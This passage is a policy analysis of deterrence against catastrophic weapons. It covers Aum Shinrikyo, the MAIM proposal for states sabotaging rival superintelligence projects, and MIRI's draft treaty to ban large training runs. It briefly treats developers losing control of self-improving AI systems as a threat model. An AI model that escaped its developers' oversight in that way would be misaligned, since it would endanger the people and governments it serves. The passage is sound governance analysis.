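A group that cannot make a weapon might get one from a government, but a government has a known territory that other states can retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state to retaliate in proportion to an attack, so even a determined sponsor should be reluctant to support a very large one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold it fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to other states or terrorists.

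This threat depends on finding the supplier. The impurities and isotope mixtures in uranium and plutonium vary with the ore, the reactor and the processing. After an explosion, scientists could compare the debris with samples or records from known programmes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that investigators would probably find the supplier even without such a match, because they usually identify the group behind a very deadly attack and few groups have state sponsors.

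The evidence may still be too ambiguous to justify a war. A laboratory match could show where material came from without showing whether an official gave it away or a thief took it. Threatening to punish governments in both cases would encourage them to guard their stocks, but discourage them from reporting a theft while the material could still be found. Investigators may also lack samples from the country they suspect. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

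Tracing would have done nothing to prevent the subway attack, since Aum had made the sarin itself.

### When threats fail

Physical prevention can start with controls, usually on chemicals, pathogens and nuclear material, though some writers now add AI chips and models. Japan banned the making and possession of sarin in April 1995, which gave the police grounds to act before anyone used it.

Surveillance is harder to target. Danzig and colleagues point out that the sect would have seemed eccentric and harmless to someone who had seen only its plan to mine uranium in Australia, and formidable to someone who had seen only its chemical work. Most strange religious groups never hurt anyone, and a state that watched them all closely would violate many people's freedom and find very few plots. Since 1999 Japan has used a narrower law that lets officials monitor groups that have already committed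 indiscriminate mass murder. This helps with Aum's successors, but not with an unknown sect that has not yet attacked.

Early arrests can delay a weapons program even when the police don't know it exists. In October 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and held them for about fifty days. The sect feared a search, so it dismantled a chemical weapons site that the police knew nothing about. The court cases then took up much of its leaders' time. The arrests didn't change the leaders' minds, and they later resumed the work.

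The last possibility is to make an attack fail or do less harm, for example with detectors, quick evacuation and hospitals that stock antidotes. These measures cannot protect every crowded place.

### What the failures say about a successor

Aum had money, scientists and years without police interference, yet most of its attacks failed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults may be especially bad at developing weapons, because paranoia and fantasy do not encourage sound scientific judgement. The sect's history supports this. Asahara demanded immediate results, rank counted for more than skill, and the sect's virologist led the work on bacteria. Secrecy also kept the leaders from recruiting the experts they needed, a problem any hidden group would face.

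But some of these weaknesses were particular to Aum. A group with a more patient leader, or one that recruited people with the right experience, would avoid several of its mistakes. Danzig and colleagues worry most about help from a government, which could supply experts as well as materials. Aum was also improving. It replaced methods that failed, and Nakagawa believed it could have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. Aum's record gives some reason to think that a similar sect would need time and make detectable mistakes, but much less reason to expect a more competent group to fail, particularly if the police are as slow to act as they were in Japan.

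## Superintelligence: the proposal of mutual sabotage

No treaty bans superintelligence, so a state that built it would break no rule that others could enforce. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would try to stop such a state anyway. Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt.

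The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being struck first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers, and they recommended that governments work to preserve this balance.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival

The argument depends on what might happen once AI research and development runs without human researchers, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A country that started one could turn a lead of a few months over its rivals into a permanent one. It might then develop weapons that made their nuclear arsenals useless. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not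 reassure Russia.

The developer could also lose control of its AI systems, since they would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. Losing control would endanger every country, so even an ally might want to stop the project.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article presenting the strategy, gives the example of China being on the verge of superintelligence. The United States might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. According to the article, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would probably reason similarly if the United States were ahead.

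Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI may improve too gradually for anyone to gain a big lead, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough missiles to retaliate. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar doubt in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human ability at a wide range of tasks.) They conclude that cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, would serve states better than racing.

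Deterrence, though, depends more on what the rival believes than on what is true. A government that expected to lose everything would have the same reason to strike even if it were mistaken.

### From espionage to missiles

MAIM relies on a ladder of responses. A government would start with espionage, which it would probably carry out anyway. If it saw a dangerous project, it could try covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres, and after that to missiles or bombs. At the top of the ladder, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists more extreme possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States to damage electronics across the country.

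Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down and lets the threatening government show that it is serious before it does anything irreversible.

Most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, with physical prevention if the threat fails. Hendrycks and his colleagues think a project would be fairly easy to wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms.

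Under the proposal, governments would take several steps to keep the standoff stable. They would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals would see as preparing to seek dominance. They would also let outsiders check where chips are and what data centres are being used for.

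### Keeping advanced AI from terrorists

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the strategy's own online summary, describes MAIM as a way to restrain what superpowers intend to do, whereas with terrorists the aim is to limit what they are able to do. A sect like Aum Shinrikyo would have no giant data centre for anyone to threaten, and its leader might welcome the catastrophe that the threat was supposed to prevent.

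Governments would therefore try to deny such groups the means. They would track advanced chips to stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard their models' weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned, and build safeguards into their public models to make it hard for customers to get help with a biological weapon. Rival states could cooperate on this more easily than on limiting their own projects, since neither the United States nor China would gain from a terrorist group having an engineered virus.

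Chips resemble uranium in that they are physical objects that come from a small number of producers. Weights are harder to control. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and each copy can be copied again. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall them afterwards.

The two parts of the strategy also conflict. MAIM works better if rival governments can see into each other's laboratories and damage what they find. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, but keeping weights from terrorists requires strong protection. A company could perhaps keep out criminals without keeping out a foreign intelligence service. If that service stole the weights, however, keeping them from terrorists would also depend on how well its government guarded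 them.

### What the threat needs

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The state being deterred must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, which the deterring state must be able to monitor and communicate clearly. The deterring state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other state would gain from the action, and that state must respond to harms and benefits.

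For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to see each other's progress, agree on what is forbidden and stop a project in time. They must also prefer striking to waiting, or nobody will believe their threats.

Suppose a government estimates that a rival's project has a 0.3 chance of causing it a loss of 1,000, because the rival comes to dominate it or loses control of its AI. The expected loss is 300. A strike with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project would reduce that loss by 240. If the strike causes the government a loss of 150, including the likely retaliation, striking is better than waiting and the threat is credible. If the chance of the loss from the project is only 0.1, the strike avoids an expected loss of 80, and the rival can expect the government to hold back. The threat becomes credible when the estimated chance passes 150 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or about 0.19.

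Early in a project, governments are likely to judge the danger to be below that point. By the time they agree that it is serious, the project may be too far along to stop, a problem that attackers of nuclear programmes also faced.

A credible threat can still fail to deter. Suppose that the rival must spend 100 on the project and would gain 1,000 if it succeeded. Even if the rival thinks a strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, its expected gain is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is more than it spends, so it goes ahead. It would give up only if it thought that chance was above 90 per cent.

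Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a related problem. A government that stops its own programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the rival, make it spend money on protection and push it towards safer methods. They add that if the rival pressed on, other governments would at least know its intentions. These are good reasons to sabotage a dangerous project, but they apply only after the threat has failed to deter the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would press on if it expected such a strong response.

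To be deterred, a rival would probably have to expect to lose more than its data centres. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that only a threat to attack other things the rival values could outweigh the prospect of world dominance. MAIM would then rely on deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would often misjudge how close the other was to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to see and may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are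 working on advanced models, and that a breakthrough could happen before foreign spies understood it. Spying could also cause a crisis, since an agent who can see how a rival is progressing can often steal the method too.

A government might see another state buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it is trying to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real attempt. Either error weakens deterrence. In the compliance condition, missed projects lower p, the chance that a state is sabotaged if it goes ahead, while false alarms raise q, the chance that it is sabotaged even if it holds back. If the government would attack 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones, the difference between p and q is 0.8. If those figures were 60 and 30 per cent, the difference would be 0.3, and the sabotage would have to do more than two and a half times as much harm to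 deter equally well.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they attribute this risk to the race to build superintelligence and say it would exist with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections.

Abecassis calls this reasoning circular in the MIRI essay. A government needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the red line, but it is supposed to secure those inspections by threatening to strike if the rival crosses it. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

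Inspectors would also need something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from a US-Soviet nuclear treaty. The treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test can show what harm an AI system might do. Inspectors could more easily check how many chips a data centre has, but that would not reveal a better algorithm.

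The threat of sabotage might even make AI projects harder to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but after the 2025 strikes Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has a similar reason to hide them.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a large fleet of AI systems that engineers the next generation on its own. This line is clearer than a ban on "AGI", a term they consider too vague to shape anyone's expectations.

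A country could still approach it by degrees, like Schelling's intruder. AI systems might first write some of an AI company's code, then most of it, then suggest experiments and finally choose which ones to run. The company would never have to announce that its human researchers had become unnecessary. Foreign governments would know less about the company's models than its developers do. Abecassis adds in the MIRI essay that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that later training and better software tools can improve a model after evaluators have tested it.

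He also thinks a red line at fully automated research leaves too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point. If the gap turned out to be shorter, they say, governments could use the inspections they had set up to enforce an earlier limit.

Their more general answer is that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

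Vague threats can deter. But a government that attacks a power grid or flies into foreign airspace knows it is committing a hostile act, whereas a company could drift into automated research while doing what it regards as ordinary work. A vague threat also gives states a reason to test its limits. Assad's forces seem to have used small amounts of sarin to find out what Obama would tolerate after he drew his red line, and a state could test its rivals in the same way by automating its research a little at a time.

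Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could then detect a violation more easily, but countries would also have to give up some useful AI.

### Hidden and protected projects

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, put new ones underground or spread a model's training across many sites. Cyberattacks have limits too. Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet broke only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. In the war games Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but he had yet to see them stop AI development. He admits the sample is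 small.

The growth of computing power also helps the defender. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing power and plans to double it every year, to 200 after one year and 400 after two. An attack destroys 90 units, but suppliers still deliver new chips as planned, 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. The country has 110 units after one year and 310 after two, and it reaches 400 less than three months behind schedule, even though the attack destroyed nine-tenths of its original chips.

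Attackers could gain more time by striking the few factories that make the most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan, but only before the target country had installed the chips it needed. More detailed modelling that includes chip factories and improving algorithms suggests that even extensive strikes would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. Attackers would have to hit dozens of sites, and the delay would shrink if the government gave the surviving chips to its leading developer. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

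Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would take time and money that the state could otherwise spend on winning the race. It would also warn other governments, who could then respond before the work was finished. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, while the largest projects still depend on enormous data centres, but less so if developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips or at scattered sites.

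Even partial protection can undermine the threat. In the earlier example, if dispersal cut the strike's chance of success from 80 to 40 per cent, the strike would avoid an expected loss of only 120. That is less than its cost of 150, so the government would no longer have reason to carry it out.

### The risk of nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest threat to MAIM's credibility. In 2018 the American government warned that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and their threat to attack an American data centre would then be a bluff.

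A small chance of nuclear war is enough to make waiting better than striking. Suppose that a strike brings a 0.05 chance of a nuclear war in which the attacker would lose 5,000. This raises the expected loss from striking by 250, to 400, which is more than the expected loss of 240 that the strike avoids.

The leading state could exploit this by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe this strategy as an alternative for the United States, which could also protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call it risky but think it might be no riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

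Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race for superintelligence carries a danger of escalation. Without the ladder, they say, a frightened government might go straight to war, particularly one such as Russia that has little hope of catching up. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect other governments to agree as they come to understand the stakes.

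The ladder would probably reduce the risk of a sudden war, since it gives leaders something to try before they use missiles. But its lower steps are credible because they do limited damage, which a state that expects to dominate the world may accept. The claim of self-defence is also weak under existing law, because bombing a rival's data centres over a superintelligence that it might build and might then misuse would usually count as preventive force.

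### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find each one missing or uncertain for AI. Most concern how certain retaliation was. Each side could recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and know who had launched it, and each could be confident that enough of its own weapons would survive and reach their targets. The weapons also stayed under human control, and both sides understood the situation.

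Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes an AI project. MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. Nobody has to know who carried out the sabotage either, because a government that expects its project to fail has reason to drop it whoever is responsible. They add that MAIM only has to last until states can agree on something better.

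The reply addresses several items on the list, but it also shows why MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that can always retaliate doesn't need to act quickly in a crisis, whereas a state under MAIM may lose everything if it waits too long. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes how this could lead each side to strike first because it expects the other to.

Anonymous sabotage also fits badly with the escalation ladder, which is meant to show the rival that it has gone too far. A developer who blames a failed training run on faulty equipment learns nothing about what another government will tolerate, and Stuxnet had the same limitation.

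As Fujimoto and Benz note, AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies, rather than governments, lead its development. A threat against the United States would therefore have to persuade its government to restrain those companies.

### Would governments do it?

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected this, would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

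Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second step already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay would be the product of the first two steps, 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is better understood as the chance that the United States also backs down. All three probabilities are Delaney's own judgement, and he presents them as such.

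Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, makes the first step look less certain. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. He also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might be difficult. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to risk a war over an American project.

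Stokes also considers what the United States should do if China takes the lead. He recommends that it hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. Theft would narrow China's lead without destroying anything, but it would leave two countries with a dangerous system.

In the passages TechRadar quotes, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and describes missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, but TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes the proposal sound like a call for war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be reckless to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future.

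In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. TechRadar reports that missiles knocked some American military capabilities offline, and treats this as evidence that such attacks work well against AI systems. The attacks suggest that large data centres are hard to protect. But Iran was trying to hurt an enemy it was already fighting, whereas an American or Chinese leader who bombed the other country's data centres in peacetime would start a war with a nuclear power. Temporarily disrupting a cloud service is also much easier than stopping a country from developing superintelligence.

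## Superintelligence: treaties enforced by sanctions and force

Under MAIM, each government would decide which foreign AI projects to sabotage. A treaty would set the limits in advance and specify how members may respond to violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a full draft of such a treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of preventing superintelligence.

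A second proposal is for a coalition of middle powers, countries that can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. The plan assumes that neither superpower will join at first, so the coalition would have to pressure both.

### What MIRI's agreement would ban

MIRI's draft agreement would forbid members from building superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, or say how close a project was to meeting it. The draft therefore bans earlier steps that inspectors can measure, above all large training runs (the computations that turn data into a working model).

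Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would rule out new models on the scale of some already in use. Companies could keep running existing models but give them only limited further training.

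An unauthorised run above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to establish the owner's intentions, as they must with a tank of chlorine. But the rule would also apply to a company's translation program that exceeded the limit, unless the company obtained an exemption.

A limit on computing would not work for long on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21, few enough that training it would need no permission. Members would therefore also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Work on specialised systems, such as medical diagnosis,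 could continue.

### Finding the chips

Within 120 days, members would have to declare every set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a smaller set could hardly reach the banned level.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials would interview AI researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to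 keep track of many of them.

Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Each government would lead the search on its own territory, so a government that meant to cheat could search badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of an early agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines, so that countries would have less reason to suspect each other of hiding them.

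A member that suspected another of breaking the agreement could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve the request unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections much harder to block. The two superpowers would still have inspectors at each other's declared sites and spies elsewhere, but the veto would protect the countries most able to run a secret project.

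### Penalties short of force

Under MIRI's agreement, a government accused by another member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand closer monitoring, make a violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Each of these measures would require unanimity, so the Council could punish a small country but not the United States or China.

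Countries outside the agreement would struggle to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, while members could keep using theirs under supervision. This would give governments a reason to join. MIRI has since argued that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter projects elsewhere.

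The middle-power coalition would start with similar trade rules, controlling exports of AI hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition. Penalties would get harsher as a country crossed more red lines, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

Members would jointly penalize a country at each stage of its advance, even if it advanced gradually. Because they would act together, no member could leave the hard part to others, and the target would have to spread its retaliation among all of them.

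The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20 per cent of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would not meet the population condition. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both. The drafters chose thresholds high enough for the coalition to put real pressure on a superpower, so that no country would have to challenge one while the coalition was still weak.

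Such a coalition could do some damage even without a superpower. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling its machines, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working, and China makes some chips itself. The United States could also approach members separately, threatening one with tariffs and offering another a favourable trade deal. The drafters admit that their first version does not deal with this, and have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

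### When members could use force

Article XII of MIRI's draft covers "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

Any member could decide by itself to take such an action, but only with credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, was doing banned work or was about to. Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a member could skip these steps in an emergency, and it would judge for itself whether there was one. If AI were advancing quickly, almost any violation might look like an emergency.

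The attacker would have to announce what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. It would have to stop when the coalition certified that the banned work had ended, when the target had verifiably handed over or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decided the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards.

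These limits provide the assurance that Bush's final ultimatum to Saddam lacked. A government has a reason to hand over its chips if it expects the bombing to stop once it does. In the compliance condition, such a promise keeps q low. But the promise's reliability depends on the government that makes it, and the Council could not formally condemn an American or Chinese attack, since the attacker could veto the finding.

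Treaties, including the NPT, usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues state theirs openly because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think it works better when everyone knows what to expect. Doing so also let them specify the threat's limits.

Under MIRI's agreement, a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, rather than the three months the NPT requires, and let inspectors remove or disable its large sets of chips. Other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving for that purpose would be unlikely to cooperate with inspectors, so the withdrawal terms depend on the threat of attack. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China would each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

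### Is dangerous AI research an armed attack?

The middle-power drafters want members to treat egregiously dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues also invoke Article 51, and add that the danger develops so fast that pre-emptive action may be necessary.

A training run is not an attack in any ordinary sense, because it involves no weapons and harms nobody outside the data centre while it is going on. The feared catastrophe would come later, perhaps by accident. Supporters could say there may be no later chance to stop a superintelligence. But even the broad view of imminence that Milanovic considered in Iran's case requires a decision to attack, and the managers of an AI company may have no wish to hurt anyone.

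The *Caroline* standard requires an attack to be imminent, whereas Article XII of MIRI's draft also allows force when the banned activity is imminent. A member could bomb a data centre whose owner was about to start a training run slightly above the limit, if the member thought the strike necessary and proportionate. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, and none had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues have good reason to set the limit well below the point of danger, since nobody knows where that point is, but a wider safety margin weakens the claim that an attack is imminent.

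A closer precedent may be the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Nobody had attacked Britain, but it justified the bombing by the extreme danger to its coast, a defence lawyers call necessity. However, the ship was abandoned, and most lawyers would not accept necessity as an excuse for bombing another country's territory.

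Members could not solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to call AI research an attack. A treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter override their duties under other treaties. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, as MIRI proposes, but China would keep all its legal protections against a coalition it had not joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, states that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

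The Security Council offers a sounder legal basis, because it can authorise force against a threat to peace before an armed attack. A coalition led by the United States and China might obtain a resolution authorising force if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. The middle powers could not obtain one against either superpower, since each has a veto, so they have to rely on self-defence. Their declaration might still deter, because a government can fear an unlawful attack as much as a lawful one. But other governments could use the same self-defence argument to justify bombing any rival's AI laboratory.

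### How much enforcement a ban would need

*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) argues that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating. People usually justify the race by saying that the winner would gain overwhelming military power. If that is true, a country that tries to win may provoke its rivals into war and may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat everyone. Governments that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. They would need assurance that others were holding back, but few threats.

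Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a government that saw the danger would want a ban, but they doubt every leader will see it. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they imagine a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think these odds are badly wrong, but that a leader who believed them might be reckless enough to go ahead.

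Suppose the leader values success at 100 and ruin at −1,000. Building superintelligence is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 to him. To stop him, other governments must make him expect a penalty of more than 45. If they persuade him that the chance of ruin is 50 per cent rather than 5, building is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, so he has reason not to build it even without a threat.

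| Chance of ruin, in the leader's view | What building is worth to him | Expected penalty needed to stop him |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | more than 45 |
| 7% | 23 | more than 23 |
| 9% | 1 | more than 1 |
| 10% | −10 | none |
| 50% | −450 | none |

Each percentage point he adds to his estimate of the chance of ruin lowers the penalty needed to deter him by 11. Suppose sanctions would impose a loss of 100 on him, and building makes them 40 percentage points more likely. His expected penalty is 40, which does not deter him when he puts the chance of ruin at 5 per cent, because building is then worth 45 to him. If scientists persuade him that the chance is 6 per cent, building is worth only 34 and the same sanctions are enough.

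These figures assume that nobody else will build superintelligence if he holds back. Suppose instead that he expects a rival to build it, and that he would lose 100 if the rival came to dominate him and 1,000 if the rival's system killed everyone. At a 50 per cent chance of ruin, his expected loss from building is still 450, but his expected loss from leaving it to the rival is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550. He therefore races to build it, even though he thinks it is as likely as not to kill him. He would hold back if he thought the chance that the rival would cheat was below 450 ÷ 550, or about 82 per cent, and even poor inspections could persuade him of that.

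A mildly worried leader needs more assurance that his rival isn't cheating. At a 10 per cent chance of ruin, which Scher and colleagues describe as a common estimate among experts, his expected loss is 10 if he builds and 190 if he leaves it to the rival. He holds back only if he puts the chance of cheating below about 5 per cent. An expected penalty of 40 would raise that threshold to about 26 per cent. Threats can therefore make up for imperfect inspections as well as for leaders' doubts about the danger. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds for thoroughly frightened leaders, but those who are only somewhat worried would need much more enforcement.

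Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a leader who dismissed the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition of countries such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain. The leader would only have to believe that the coalition's members consider superintelligence deadly and will act on that belief. This argument is persuasive for a smaller country. But if the unconvinced leader governs the United States or China, the coalition has lost one of its strongest members and faces a nuclear power. MIRI's plan therefore depends on persuading the leaders of both countries.

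### Where the threats could fail

The middle-power drafters do not make the same assumption, but they admit that their economic threats may come too late. A superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Suppose that it values this chance at 600 and loses 100 for each year of isolation. It has reason to stop if it expects to need ten years, since it would lose 1,000, but it will carry on if it expects to need only two and lose 200. The drafters therefore want the agreement in place early, and hope that sanctions would at least give members time to prepare a military threat.

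Middle powers would probably not attack American or Chinese data centres. Doing so would invite retaliation from a nuclear power, and few middle powers have the means to destroy such targets. Even strong countries have often held back against weaker ones. The United States did not bomb North Korea in 1994 for fear of a war in Korea, and it left most of Assad's chlorine attacks unpunished.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that leaders who expected their own children to die would act, even at the risk of war. That may be true of leaders who were certain of the danger. But governments would probably have to decide whether to act based on disputed intelligence about a project, while experts still disagreed about how dangerous it was. MIRI's Article XII also permits members to act but doesn't require any of them to.

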